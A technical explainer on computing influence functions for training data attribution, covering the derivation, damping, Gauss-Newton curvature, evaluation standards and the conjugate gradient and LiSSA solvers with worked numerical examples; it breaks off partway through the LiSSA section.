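# Computing Influence Functions with LiSSA and Conjugate Gradients

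## Influence scores as a linear system

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were weighted slightly more or less. The idea comes from robust statistics. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) trace it from Hampel's 1968 doctoral dissertation, through Jaeckel's "infinitesimal jackknife" in 1972, to a closed formula published by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Problems in that period were small, and one of Cook and Weisberg's datasets had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

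Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to modern machine learning, where it is used for training data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from). They used it to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset and to explain why a model that predicted hospital readmissions made errors on children. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the training texts that influenced the answers of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size the difficulty is almost entirely computational. The formula contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and that matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. But we can still solve a system of linear equations in that matrix by successive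 approximation. Koh and Liang proposed two ways to do this: conjugate gradients, a standard method of numerical analysis, and LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which works from random samples of the data.

### The formula

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, θ the vector of p parameters, and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss C(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now put a little extra weight ε on one example z. The new optimum θ̂(ε) minimises C(θ) + εL(z, θ), and at a minimum the gradient vanishes:

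∇C(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so one may differentiate both sides with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term gives the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of C at θ̂, times the rate at which the optimum moves. The second gives the gradient of the loss on z:

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Few people care about the parameters themselves. What they want to explain is some output f(θ), such as the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a sentence. This output is the query, and g = ∇f(θ̂) is its gradient. By the chain rule,

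df/dε = −gᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z from the training set amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in f on removal is (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Sign conventions differ between papers. If f is a test loss, a positive derivative means z is harmful, because more weight on z raises the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) read scores this way in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, instead score the removal of z, which drops the minus sign.

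If H were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of two gradients, which is large when the query and the training example pull the parameters in the same direction. Koh and Liang showed why this is not enough by training a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scoring the training images against a test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of the harmful images were 7s. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss curves steeply, the other points hold the parameters in place and a single example can barely shift them, but it meets little resistance along a flat direction.

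### Assumptions, damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex in the parameters, and that training has reached the minimum. At the minimum, the gradient in the first equation is zero. Strict convexity, in the form Koh and Liang use, makes H positive definite and therefore invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions.

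In neural networks, H can have zero or negative eigenvalues, and Grosse and colleagues give two reasons. An overparameterised network has many equally good optima, so H can be singular. Practitioners also usually stop training before convergence, where H may have negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space that H only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor, which equals the curvature of the loss along that direction. The loss is flat along a direction with a zero eigenvalue and curves downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue.

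The usual repair has two parts. The first is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for some λ > 0 and so adds λ to every eigenvalue. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a convolutional network that had not converged. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the training objective, which keeps the new parameters near the old ones. Damping therefore changes the scores as well as making the matrix invertible.

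The second part replaces H itself with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. The chain rule splits the Hessian of each example's loss into two terms. The first is JᵀH_ŷJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_ŷ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The second term sums the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. G averages the first term over the training set and drops the second, as if the network were linear in its parameters near θ̂. When the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI is positive definite for any λ > 0. Most recent work therefore computes gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), where θ̂ now denotes the parameters at the point where training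 stopped. The algebra of the solvers is the same for either matrix as long as the damped version is positive definite, so H can denote both except where the difference matters.

### What to compare a score with

After these substitutions, it is no longer obvious what quantity the score estimates. Researchers have used three different standards to evaluate scores, and these can lead to very different conclusions about the same scores.

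The original test is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting z, training again, and recording how much the query's value changes. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For their unconverged convolutional network, which had only 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86. Bae and colleagues found much lower correlations, between −0.55 and 0.45, when they compared influence estimates with retraining from scratch for five networks on MNIST. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of examples, because large effects are easier to predict than typical ones. Koh and Liang tested the 100 training images with the largest scores, while Bae and colleagues deleted 20 images at random. Koh and Liang also started retraining from the already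 trained parameters, but this alone does not explain the difference. When Bae and colleagues did the same, the correlations were still between −0.28 and 0.51.

Their explanation was that the score answers another question, and they wrote that question down. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the solution, as a function of ε, of a modified training problem:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ̂) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

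Here Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on training example i. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the outputs, y the new outputs and ŷ the old ones, then Dᵢ = ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ) − ∇ℓ(ŷ)ᵀ(y − ŷ). This is how much the loss at y exceeds its linear approximation around ŷ. It is zero when the outputs have not changed and, for a convex loss, never negative. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, the second changes the weight on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. For squared error or cross-entropy, the first term can be read as the training loss on a dataset whose labels are the trained model's own predictions.

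At ε = 0 the solution is θ̂ by construction, whether or not training had converged, so the step of the derivation that fails for ordinary networks is valid here. Differentiating gives −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the consequence that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact influence for the PBRF and an approximation only for other targets. A computed score can differ from the PBRF for only two reasons: ε is too large for a linear estimate, or the solver computed the inverse inaccurately. In the MNIST comparison, correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Rank correlations, which matter more for finding the top examples, were less consistent and fell to 0.52 for one small convolutional network.

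That makes the PBRF the cleanest test of a solver, but its relevance is open to dispute. A reader of the online explainer *Influence functions* asked why it matters, when the purpose of attribution is to learn what the model would have been without the example. Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples does not require the exact leave-one-out answer. Grosse and colleagues check their estimates against the PBRF but leave open how well it captures the training phenomena they want to understand, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

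The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares influence scores with the results of actual retraining. Wang and colleagues draw 100 random halves of the training set, train on each half with several random seeds, and average the query's value over the seeds. Their prediction for each half is the sum of the influence scores of its examples. With the signs set so that a positive score means the example raises the output, the LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 measured values, averaged over 100 queries. Computing it takes a lot of compute. For GPT-2, a small language model, the measured values alone required 1,000 fine-tuning runs. The LDS is also a severe test of a formula derived for an infinitesimal ε, because it removes half the data at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples. However,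 the LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so getting every effect wrong by the same positive factor does not lower the score.

### Products with the Hessian

Computing the formula directly requires forming H, which takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it, which takes on the order of p³. H also has p² entries to store. For the MNIST logistic regression, that is about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. A network with a million parameters is tiny by current standards, but its Hessian has a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes in single precision, and inverting it takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations.

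Both solvers avoid this because they never need H itself. They need only its product with one vector at a time, the Hessian-vector product (HVP), and that is cheap. The Hessian is the derivative of the gradient, so Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v:

Hv = limit, as r → 0, of [∇C(θ + rv) − ∇C(θ)] / r

A finite difference of two gradients approximates Hv, but a large r biases the estimate and a small r causes rounding errors. With a small r, the computer loses digits when it adds a tiny number to a large one, and again when it subtracts two nearly equal vectors. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) avoids these errors by taking the limit analytically. The program that computes the gradient is a sequence of elementary operations, and differentiating each one in the direction v gives a second program, about as long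 as the first, that outputs exactly Hv. This takes time and memory proportional to p, whereas multiplying by a stored Hessian takes time and memory proportional to p².

Automatic differentiation software now does this in a line or two of code. One method differentiates the gradient in the direction v. Another takes the dot product of the gradient with v and backpropagates through the resulting number. In theory, an HVP takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, timed both on an Nvidia A100 processor for a residual network, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In the JAX library, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, perhaps because the benchmark could not use PyTorch's compiler there. Products with G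 are just as easy to compute. One pass computes Jv, the result is multiplied by H_ŷ, and a second pass applies Jᵀ.

These figures are per example. Since C is an average over the training set, an exact HVP requires a pass over all n examples, while a random batch gives an unbiased but noisy estimate with much less computation. Conjugate gradients need an exact or nearly exact product, but LiSSA can use the noisy estimate.

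### One solve for each query

A fast way to multiply by H does not provide a way to multiply by H⁻¹. Pearlmutter noted this and suggested using conjugate gradients to compute the inverse product. Each inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP) requires its own solver run, perhaps hundreds or thousands of HVPs long, so the compute needed for an attribution depends on how many iHVPs it requires.

Read from right to left, gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) calls for one solve per training example, 55,000 of them for MNIST. But H + λI is symmetric, so the same number comes out if one first solves

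(H + λI)u = g

and then takes the dot product of u with each training gradient. The vector u depends on the query and on the model, and on no particular training example. One solve therefore covers the whole training set. Koh and Liang precompute u for each test point in this way, and Grosse and colleagues count this order of operations among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining, where every candidate example would need a run of its own.

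A search for the most influential examples still needs the gradient of every candidate, which Wang and colleagues liken to a backward pass over the entire training set. Each new query also has a different g, so the solver has to start again.

### A quadratic to minimise

Both methods find u by treating the linear system as an optimisation problem. Consider the function

q(u) = ½uᵀ(H + λI)u − gᵀu

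The gradient of q is (H + λI)u − g, which is zero exactly when u solves the system. If H + λI is positive definite, q has a single minimum, at the iHVP, and any descent method run for long enough will reach it. Each step needs one HVP to compute the gradient. Koh and Liang introduce conjugate gradients through this quadratic, and Wang and colleagues show that the LiSSA recursion is gradient descent on it with random batches. The descent updates u, which has one entry per model parameter, and leaves the parameters themselves fixed at θ̂.

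How quickly an iterative method reaches the minimum depends on the shape of the bowl, described by its condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of H + λI divided by the smallest. When κ = 1, the bowl is round and the steepest way down leads straight to the minimum. When κ is large, the bowl is a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor, and an iterative method tends to make fast progress in the steep directions and then slow progress along the floor. Wang and colleagues note that the curvature matrices of trained networks typically have large condition numbers. If H is not positive definite, one can instead minimise ‖Hu − g‖², which always has a minimum, but Pearlmutter warns that this squares the condition number.

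A problem with three parameters is enough to show the behaviour. Let H be diagonal with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01, let the query gradient be g = (1, 1, 1), and set λ = 0.01. With a diagonal matrix the system splits into three separate divisions:

| Direction | Curvature | Curvature + λ | Entry of g | Exact entry of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 10 | 10.01 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Middle | 1 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.990 |
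| Flat | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 |

The condition number is 10.01/0.02, or about 500. Using a diagonal matrix loses no generality, because any symmetric matrix is diagonal in the coordinates of its eigenvectors, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change how conjugate gradients or LiSSA behaves. The example is artificial in that the answer is visible in advance. In a real network, nobody knows the eigenvectors, and there are millions of them or more.

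If two training examples have gradients of the same length, one along the steep direction and one along the flat, their dot products with u are 0.1 and 50. The flat direction therefore almost entirely determines the ranking, and it is also where the solver gets the weakest signal of its error. If a solver has found the first two entries of u exactly and has reached 45 in the third, that entry is still short by 5, but the gradient of q, the only indication of error available to the solver, has already fallen from about 1.7 at u = 0 to 0.1.

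## Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method (CG) solves a linear system with a symmetric positive definite matrix, using only products of that matrix with vectors. Numerical analysts usually credit it to Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel, who published it in 1952. To compute an influence score, CG approaches the iHVP by minimizing the quadratic function q step by step, as gradient descent does, but it chooses its directions so that no step undoes the progress of an earlier one.

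### The algorithm

Write A for the damped matrix H + λI. The method keeps three vectors, each with one entry per parameter: the current estimate u, the residual r = g − Au, and a search direction d. It starts from u₀ = 0, so that r₀ = g, and sets d₀ = r₀. Each step k then runs through six lines:

1. w = Adₖ
2. αₖ = rₖᵀrₖ / dₖᵀw
3. uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + αₖdₖ
4. rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − αₖw
5. βₖ = rₖ₊₁ᵀrₖ₊₁ / rₖᵀrₖ
6. dₖ₊₁ = rₖ₊₁ + βₖdₖ

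Only line 1 takes much compute, because it calculates an HVP. Line 2 computes the exact step from uₖ along dₖ that minimizes q, and line 3 takes that step. (If A has a negative eigenvalue, dₖᵀw can be negative and q may have no minimum along dₖ.) The residual is the negative gradient of q, so it points in the direction of steepest descent, and line 4 updates it without a second HVP. Lines 5 and 6 form the next search direction by adding a multiple of dₖ to the new residual.

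That last correction is what separates CG from steepest descent, which would simply take dₖ₊₁ = rₖ₊₁. In a narrow valley, steepest descent zigzags. It crosses the valley, turns, crosses back, and keeps repeating directions it has already used. The value of βₖ in line 5 makes the new direction conjugate to the old one, meaning that dₖ₊₁ᵀAdₖ = 0. To see what this buys, write u as a sum of conjugate directions, u = Σ aᵢdᵢ, and put it into q:

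q(u) = Σ [½aᵢ² dᵢᵀAdᵢ − aᵢgᵀdᵢ]

Because all the cross terms vanish, the minimisation over many dimensions separates into independent one-dimensional problems. Each step solves one of them, and later steps don't undo the solution. After k steps, uₖ minimises q over the subspace spanned by the first k directions.

CG keeps each new search direction conjugate to all the earlier ones without storing them all, as older conjugate-direction methods had to. *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing Pain* (Shewchuk, 1994) shows that each new residual is automatically conjugate to every earlier direction except the latest, so one correction is enough. For a network with a billion parameters, this means storing four vectors (counting w) instead of hundreds.

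Line 4 doesn't use u, so small rounding errors accumulate and r drifts away from the true residual g − Au. Shewchuk recommends occasionally recomputing the residual from its definition. Fisher and colleagues recompute it at every step in their pseudocode for influence functions, which doubles the number of HVPs. Rounding errors also make the directions slowly lose their conjugacy, which is harder to fix. According to Shewchuk, mathematicians dropped CG in the 1960s for this reason and returned to it in the 1970s, when they had evidence that it worked well as an approximate method if stopped early.

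### How fast it converges

The standard bound on the error uses a norm adapted to the problem, ‖e‖_A = √(eᵀAe). If u* is the exact solution, then

‖uₖ − u*‖_A ≤ 2 · [(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵏ · ‖u₀ − u*‖_A

This norm suits influence scores. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the score of a training example with gradient v is at most ‖uₖ − u*‖_A · √(vᵀA⁻¹v). Since q(uₖ) − q(u*) is half of ‖uₖ − u*‖_A², a solver that nearly minimizes q also gets the scores nearly right, except possibly for examples where √(vᵀA⁻¹v) is very large.

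The lecture notes *Convex Quadratics I* show that gradient descent with the best fixed step size has the same kind of bound, with κ in place of √κ. In the three-curvature example, where κ is about 500, each step multiplies the CG bound by 0.914 and the gradient descent bound by 0.996. CG needs 60 steps to guarantee that the error falls to a hundredth of its starting value, and gradient descent needs about 1,150.

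CG actually needs three:

| After step | Steep entry of u | Middle entry | Flat entry | Length of residual | q(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 2.12 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 2.040 | 2.254 | 1.43 | −2.19 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 50 | 0 | −25.55 |

The three step lengths are 0.27, 0.80 and 22.8. The middle entry goes from 0.27 to 2.04 and back to 0.99. It can move back because conjugacy preserves progress along the search directions, which are mixtures of the steep, middle and flat directions. The residual is longer after the first step than before it, even though q has fallen. Almost all the progress that matters for the ranking comes in the last step. After two steps the flat entry is 2.25, when it should be 50.

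Both the early finish and the late arrival of the flat entry follow from a way of writing the error as a polynomial. Every iterate after k steps is a combination of g, Ag, A²g and so on up to Aᵏ⁻¹g, a set of vectors that spans what numerical analysts call a Krylov subspace. It follows that the error has the form

uₖ − u* = Pₖ(A)(u₀ − u*)

where Pₖ is a polynomial of degree at most k with Pₖ(0) = 1. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the method multiplies the starting error by Pₖ(μ). Gradient descent also produces such polynomials, but the CG iterate corresponds to the best one of all, the one that makes the final value of q smallest. If A has m distinct eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₘ, the polynomial

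(1 − μ/μ₁)(1 − μ/μ₂) ⋯ (1 − μ/μₘ)

has degree m, equals 1 at zero, and vanishes at every eigenvalue. In exact arithmetic CG must therefore finish within m steps, however many parameters there are. The example has three distinct eigenvalues. The flat entry comes last because its eigenvalue, 0.02, lies so close to zero, where the polynomial has to equal 1. With two roots to place, the best polynomial still has the value 0.955 there, so 95.5% of the starting error remains.

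Clusters help for the same reason. If a hundred eigenvalues lie close together, a single root among them makes the polynomial small at all of them. Toledo and Avron note in *Combinatorial Preconditioners* that CG converges rapidly on clustered spectra and that the √κ bound is tight only when the eigenvalues are badly spread out. A few very large eigenvalues slow CG only slightly, since each needs just one root. Suppose that 50 eigenvalues of H are far above λ and all the others lie between 0 and λ. Damping moves the others to between λ and 2λ, where they form a cluster with a condition number of at most 2. Placing a root at each large eigenvalue takes 50 steps, after which the bound shrinks almost sixfold per step, whatever the overall κ.

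The condition number κ alone can be a poor guide to the number of steps CG needs. The lecture notes report a CG run on a problem with 200 unknowns and eigenvalues 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, for which κ is about eight million. By the √κ bound, reducing the error a hundredfold could take more than 7,000 steps, but in exact arithmetic CG needs at most 200 because there are only 200 distinct eigenvalues. This limit is not useful for a large network, which may have millions of distinct eigenvalues. The number of steps then depends on how many of them lie well above the damping.

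### Full passes over the data

CG needs few steps, but each step is a full pass over the training set because line 1 needs an exact HVP. According to Fisher and colleagues, one solve takes on the order of n√κ · log(Δ/ε) single-example HVPs, where Δ is the squared A-norm of the solution and ε is the tolerated squared error. If each HVP takes as much computation as two gradients, a 60-step solve for a single query takes as much as computing every training gradient 120 times. Stochastic solvers avoid multiplying n by √κ.

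CG fails when each HVP uses a fresh random batch, as each gradient does in stochastic gradient descent, although this would reduce computation. In the three-curvature example, suppose the first and third steps use the correct matrix, but the second step's batch has a steep curvature of 11 instead of 10, with the other two curvatures correct. The second step hardly changes, but line 6 then builds a third direction that is conjugate to the second under the wrong matrix. This direction has a steep component of 0.16 where there should be almost none. Moving along it climbs the steep wall of the valley, so the exact line search stops after 5.8 units instead of 22.8. The run ends at u = (1.04, 1.93, 14.6), whereas the correct answer is (0.10, 0.99, 50).

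If the steep curvature had been 11 in all three steps, CG would have returned (0.09, 0.99, 50), which is wrong by 9% in the entry that matters least. The error in the matrix is the same size in both cases, but the first run fails because the matrix changed between steps. The step lengths, the conjugacy of the directions, and the shortcut for the residual in line 4 all assume that every product came from the same A. Gradient descent doesn't carry directions or residuals from one step to the next, so a noisy product disturbs it only by the noise itself.

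### Hessian-free optimisation

Researchers faced this problem in training neural networks before they faced it in influence functions. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, used CG inside an optimiser. Each step of Newton's method solves a linear system in the damped curvature matrix, which is the influence system with minus the training gradient in place of g. Hessian-free optimisation solves this system approximately by CG, updates the parameters, and repeats with the new curvature. The idea had been known for decades as the truncated Newton method, but Martens found that off-the-shelf versions either did not work on neural networks or were far too slow. Koh and Liang later referred readers to this paper for the details of CG, and most of Martens's modifications are also relevant to influence computations.

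Martens used the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, for which CG is guaranteed to work with any positive λ. Products with G also took about half the memory of products with H and ran nearly twice as fast. G gave consistently better search directions, even where H had no negative curvature.

The solves were truncated. Running CG to the end could take as many steps as there are parameters, so the question is when to stop. The usual test is whether the residual has become short enough, and Martens argued that this is the wrong quantity. CG lowers q at every step, but the residual, in the paper's words, "fluctuates wildly up and down" and begins to shrink steadily only near the end. (In the small example it rose at the first step.) Martens's rule stops at step i once i > k, q(uᵢ) < 0 and

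[q(uᵢ) − q(uᵢ₋ₖ)] / q(uᵢ) < kε

with ε = 0.0005 and k equal to 10 or a tenth of i, whichever is larger. In other words, the run ends when q has improved by less than 0.05% per step, averaged over the last k steps. Evaluating q costs almost nothing, since q(u) = −½uᵀ(g + r) and the method already has both vectors.

Given the score bound above, progress in q is also the more sensible test for influence functions, though it doesn't guarantee an accurate solution. A slow stretch can precede a large improvement, and the remaining error lies mostly along flat directions. Martens tried several rules that stopped the runs sooner, and they sped up early training but led to worse results in the long run. Martens suggests that this is because short runs make progress along fewer directions of low curvature. An influence score is computed directly from the solution, so this loss becomes an error in the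 score. When the solve starts at zero, gᵀuₖ rises at every step towards gᵀA⁻¹g, so a truncated solve always understates the query's influence on itself. In the example, the estimate is 0.8, then 4.4, then the correct 51.1.

Martens also started each run from the previous run's solution, and reported that this warm start improved performance by an order of magnitude. It helped even when the old solution had a much worse value of q than zero did. The old solution was probably wrong mainly along steep directions, which CG corrects within a few steps, and still roughly right along flat ones, where CG takes longest to converge. Successive Newton systems have similar matrices and similar right-hand sides, but two unrelated influence queries share the matrix but not g, so there is no particular reason for their solutions to be close. A warm start makes more sense for solving the same query again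 with a slightly different λ, or at a nearby checkpoint of the same training run.

With these changes, Hessian-free optimisation trained deep autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) from random starting weights. On a dataset of synthetic curves, its training error was 0.11, compared with 0.74 for the earlier method of layer-by-layer pre-training followed by fine-tuning. It lost its advantage as a training method when *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) showed that stochastic gradient descent could reach the same levels of performance with a well-designed initialisation and a slowly increasing momentum schedule.

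### One subsample for the whole solve

Martens avoided a full pass over the data for every HVP by drawing a new mini-batch for each CG run and keeping it fixed until the run ended. The matrix therefore stayed the same throughout a run, and the method could store each example's activations and reuse them across products. The batches were large: 5,000 of 20,000 images for the curves, 7,500 of 60,000 for MNIST, and 5,175 of 103,500 for a set of faces. Very small batches contained too little information about the curvature to give a good direction. The best size grew as training went on but seemed unrelated to the size of the dataset, which is encouraging for very large datasets. The gradient on the right-hand side still came from all the data, since a run needs only one gradient but perhaps hundreds of HVPs.

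Other optimisers of the period also estimated curvature from part of the data. Vinyals and Povey (2011), in *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning*, built a Krylov subspace explicitly and used a subset of the training examples to find the best point in it. Kiros (2013), in *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization*, unlike Martens, used mini-batches for the gradient as well as the curvature.

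A fixed subsample is also practical for influence scores, and it leaves the right-hand side g unchanged because g depends only on the query. But CG then converges to the solution of a different system, (H_S + λI)u = g, where H_S is the average over the sample S. More steps only bring it closer to that wrong solution. Martens observed the same problem in training, where running CG past a certain point can do harm if the batch is unrepresentative or the damping is too low. This is probably because later steps depend on higher powers of the matrix, and therefore on finer details of the sample.

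Averaging over many subsamples does not remove the error, because the average of inverses is not the inverse of the average. Suppose that in the three-curvature example, half the subsamples have a curvature of 0 in the flat direction and the other half have 0.02, so that the mean is the correct 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the flat entry of u is 100 or 33.3, which averages to 66.7, while the correct value is 50. When the damped matrices are positive definite, the expected value of gᵀ(H_S + λI)⁻¹g is never below the true value.

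The error from subsampling is worst in directions where the sample has no curvature. Martens points out that the rank of G is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. With a sample of 1,000 images and a network with ten outputs, at most 10,000 directions have any curvature. If the network has a million parameters, the solver just divides the component of g by λ in each of the remaining directions, of which there are at least 990,000. The full dataset would have significant curvature in some of these directions, and there the subsample makes u too large.

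A less obvious distortion affects the ranking. A training example in the sample contributes to H_S with weight 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of examples sampled, and one outside it contributes nothing. For a model with a single output, let J be the row of derivatives of that output on the example, h the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and A′ the damped matrix without this example's own term. By the Sherman-Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, including the example divides its score by

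1 + (h/|S|) · JA′⁻¹Jᵀ

With h = 0.1, |S| = 1,000 and JA′⁻¹Jᵀ = 10,000, this halves the score. An identical example outside the sample would keep its full score. Computing the curvature from examples that are not candidates avoids this unequal treatment, but not the rest of the bias.

Such errors do less harm in optimisation than in attribution. Martens's procedure compared the predicted fall in the loss with the actual one, adjusted λ accordingly, and could return to an earlier CG iterate if the loss was lower there. If one bad batch exaggerated a direction, the next run, with another batch, would probably correct it. In an influence computation, u is the final product, and there is no loss to evaluate that would reveal a bad solve. Detecting one would require solving again with more data or retraining the model.

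### The exact reference on MNIST

Sufficiently small problems don't require these compromises. Koh and Liang used full-data CG for their MNIST logistic regression, where each step required one HVP for each of the 55,000 training images. An exact solution could have taken up to 7,840 steps, one per parameter, or about 430 million single-example HVPs, but they note that far fewer steps usually give a good approximation. The penalty on large weights, with a coefficient of 0.01, helped by keeping the Hessian's smallest eigenvalues away from zero.

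Koh and Liang (2017) picked a test image that the model had misclassified and used CG to solve for its inverse-Hessian-vector product u. They then ran the leave-one-out test on the 500 training images with the largest influence scores in absolute value. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, which is evidence for the influence formula itself because CG had contributed practically no error. They repeated the comparison using the stochastic estimate instead of CG. Since the model, test image and retraining were the same, any loss of accuracy would have been due to the stochastic estimate. They also used CG, with damping, for their small convolutional network.

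## LiSSA, the stochastic Neumann series

CG fails when the matrix changes between steps, which rules out small random batches. LiSSA draws a new batch at every step, and the batch can be a single training example. It usually needs many more steps than CG, but on a large dataset each step can take tens of thousands of times less computation.

### From the geometric series to a recursion

For any number a between 0 and 2, the geometric series gives

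1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + ⋯

so one can find a reciprocal using only multiplication and addition. The Neumann series is the same formula for a matrix M:

M⁻¹ = I + (I − M) + (I − M)² + (I − M)³ + ⋯

We can check the series by multiplying the sum of its terms up to the power T by M = I − (I − M). Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving I − (I − M)^(T+1). If M is symmetric and all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, (I − M)^(T+1) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the sum approaches M⁻¹.

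The damped Hessian A = H + λI may have eigenvalues far above 2, so the method first shrinks it by a small positive factor η, the step size. Setting M = ηA and multiplying both sides by ηg gives the iHVP:

A⁻¹g = η · [g + (I − ηA)g + (I − ηA)²g + ⋯]

Nobody has to compute the powers separately. If s₀ = g and

sₜ = g + (I − ηA)sₜ₋₁

then s₁ contains the first two terms in the bracket, s₂ the first three, and so on. Each step multiplies everything accumulated so far by I − ηA and adds g again, which takes one HVP. After enough steps, ηsₜ is close to the iHVP. Writing uₜ = ηsₜ puts the recursion in a more convenient form:

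uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η(Auₜ₋₁ − g)

This version converges to A⁻¹g from any starting point, including zero. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ημ.

In the three-curvature example, η = 0.09 makes these factors 0.099 for the steep direction, 0.909 for the middle one and 0.998 for the flat one. Starting from zero and using the exact matrix, the recursion produces:

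| After step | Steep entry of u | Middle entry | Flat entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.608 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 41.7 |
| 2,560 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 49.5 |
| Exact | 0.100 | 0.990 | 50 |

The steep entry comes within 1% of its exact value after two steps and the middle entry after 49, but the flat entry takes about 2,560 steps. CG solved the same system in three steps because its error polynomial had a root at each eigenvalue. The error polynomial for the Neumann series is (1 − ημ)ᵗ, which has all its roots at μ = 1/η.

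A step size of about 0.2, the best fixed value for this matrix, would reduce the 2,560 steps to about 1,150. But it would make the steep factor −0.996, so the steep error would change sign at every step and hardly shrink. A batch with slightly more curvature than average would make that error grow. Users of LiSSA therefore usually keep η below the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.0999 here.

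The recursion takes more steps than CG, but each step can require much less computation. On a dataset of 55,000 examples, three CG steps take 165,000 single-example HVPs, while 2,560 steps of the recursion take only 2,560 if each uses one example. This saving is useful only if sampling doesn't reduce accuracy too much.

### A fresh sample at every step

LiSSA replaces A at step t with Aₜ = Hₜ + λI, where Hₜ is the average Hessian over a small batch of randomly chosen training examples:

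sₜ = g + (I − ηAₜ)sₜ₋₁

The vector sₜ₋₁ depends only on earlier batches. If the new batch is independent of them, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so

E[sₜ] = g + (I − ηA)E[sₜ₋₁]

This is the exact recursion, with the same starting point, so s after T steps is an unbiased estimate of the Neumann series truncated after T steps. Its only bias as an estimate of the full inverse is the missing tail, which shrinks as T grows.

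The argument needs independent batches. After two steps,

s₂ = g + (I − ηA₂)g + (I − ηA₂)(I − ηA₁)g

and with independent batches the last term has expected value (I − ηA)²g. If both steps used the same batch, the last term would contain the square of a random matrix, and the mean of a square is larger than the square of the mean. This excess, accumulated over all the powers, is the bias that a fixed subsample causes in CG. In the earlier illustration with flat curvatures of 0 and 0.02, averaging the exact solutions gave a flat entry of 66.7, not 50. If the recursion instead picks one of the two curvatures at random at every step, the expected flat entry converges to 50. With η = 0.09, a single long run fluctuates around 50 with a standard deviation of about 0.75.

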